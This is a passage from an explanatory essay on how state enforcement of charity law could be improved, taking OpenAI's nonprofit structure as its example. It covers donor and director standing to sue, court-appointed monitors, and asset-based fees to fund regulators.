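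Kwon had a fair point about funding. Musk, a competitor, was suing OpenAI, so the company could reasonably ask whether he was paying the groups that supported him. It is much harder to see why a dispute over Musk's donations required Calvin's messages about a safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena is a far greater burden for a one-person charity than for OpenAI. That burden could discourage outsiders from reporting problems to the attorneys general, whose offices depend heavily on complaints.

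### How could charity enforcement be improved?

The most obvious reform is to let more people sue. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, already lets the person who set up a charitable trust enforce it. A state could extend this right to anyone who made a large gift to a nonprofit corporation on written conditions, once the attorney general has had a few months to act.

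The main objection to letting donors sue is that they may do so for their own reasons, even if any money recovered must go to the charity's purpose. An order to unwind OpenAI's for-profit company would have helped xAI even if Musk never received a dollar.

Letting beneficiaries sue is less promising when the beneficiary is all of humanity. A judge could appoint one person to represent humanity, but that person would have no obvious way to find out what humanity wanted. A smaller and probably more useful change would be to give directors a year or two after they leave a charity's board to start a case, which *Turner* does not allow.

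Another proposal is for judges to appoint monitors, outsiders who inspect an organisation and report on whether it is obeying a court order. A monitor could check whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its 2025 deal that the public can't verify, including whether managers share safety information with Kolter. Duball reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, and said they had "mishandled sensitive information". A court order could give a monitor a clear right to such information.

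Critics of monitors object to their cost and their intrusion into the board's decisions. In the NRA case, the judge refused to appoint one even after a jury found serious misuse of money. A state could meet part of this objection by having a monitor check only a few specific terms for a fixed number of years. But the state would first have to win a case or negotiate a settlement that a court could enforce.

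Finally, states could charge charities fees to pay for more investigators. The fee would need to depend on assets, because a very rich charity can have little income. The OpenAI Foundation reported gross receipts of only $691,271 on its 2024 tax return. A yearly fee of 0.01% on its $130 billion stake would raise $13 million, enough for about 65 investigators at $200,000 each. The states that answered the 2013–14 survey had only about 355 people in total doing this work.

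The usual objection is that fees take money from charitable work, though at that rate the Foundation would lose little. A more serious problem is that the regulator would come to depend on the largest charities it supervises. If California's charity office got most of its budget from OpenAI, it would have one more reason to keep OpenAI in the state and avoid a fight with it. The legislature could reduce this risk by putting the fees into a general fund and setting the office's budget separately, but then the legislature could spend the fees on something else.
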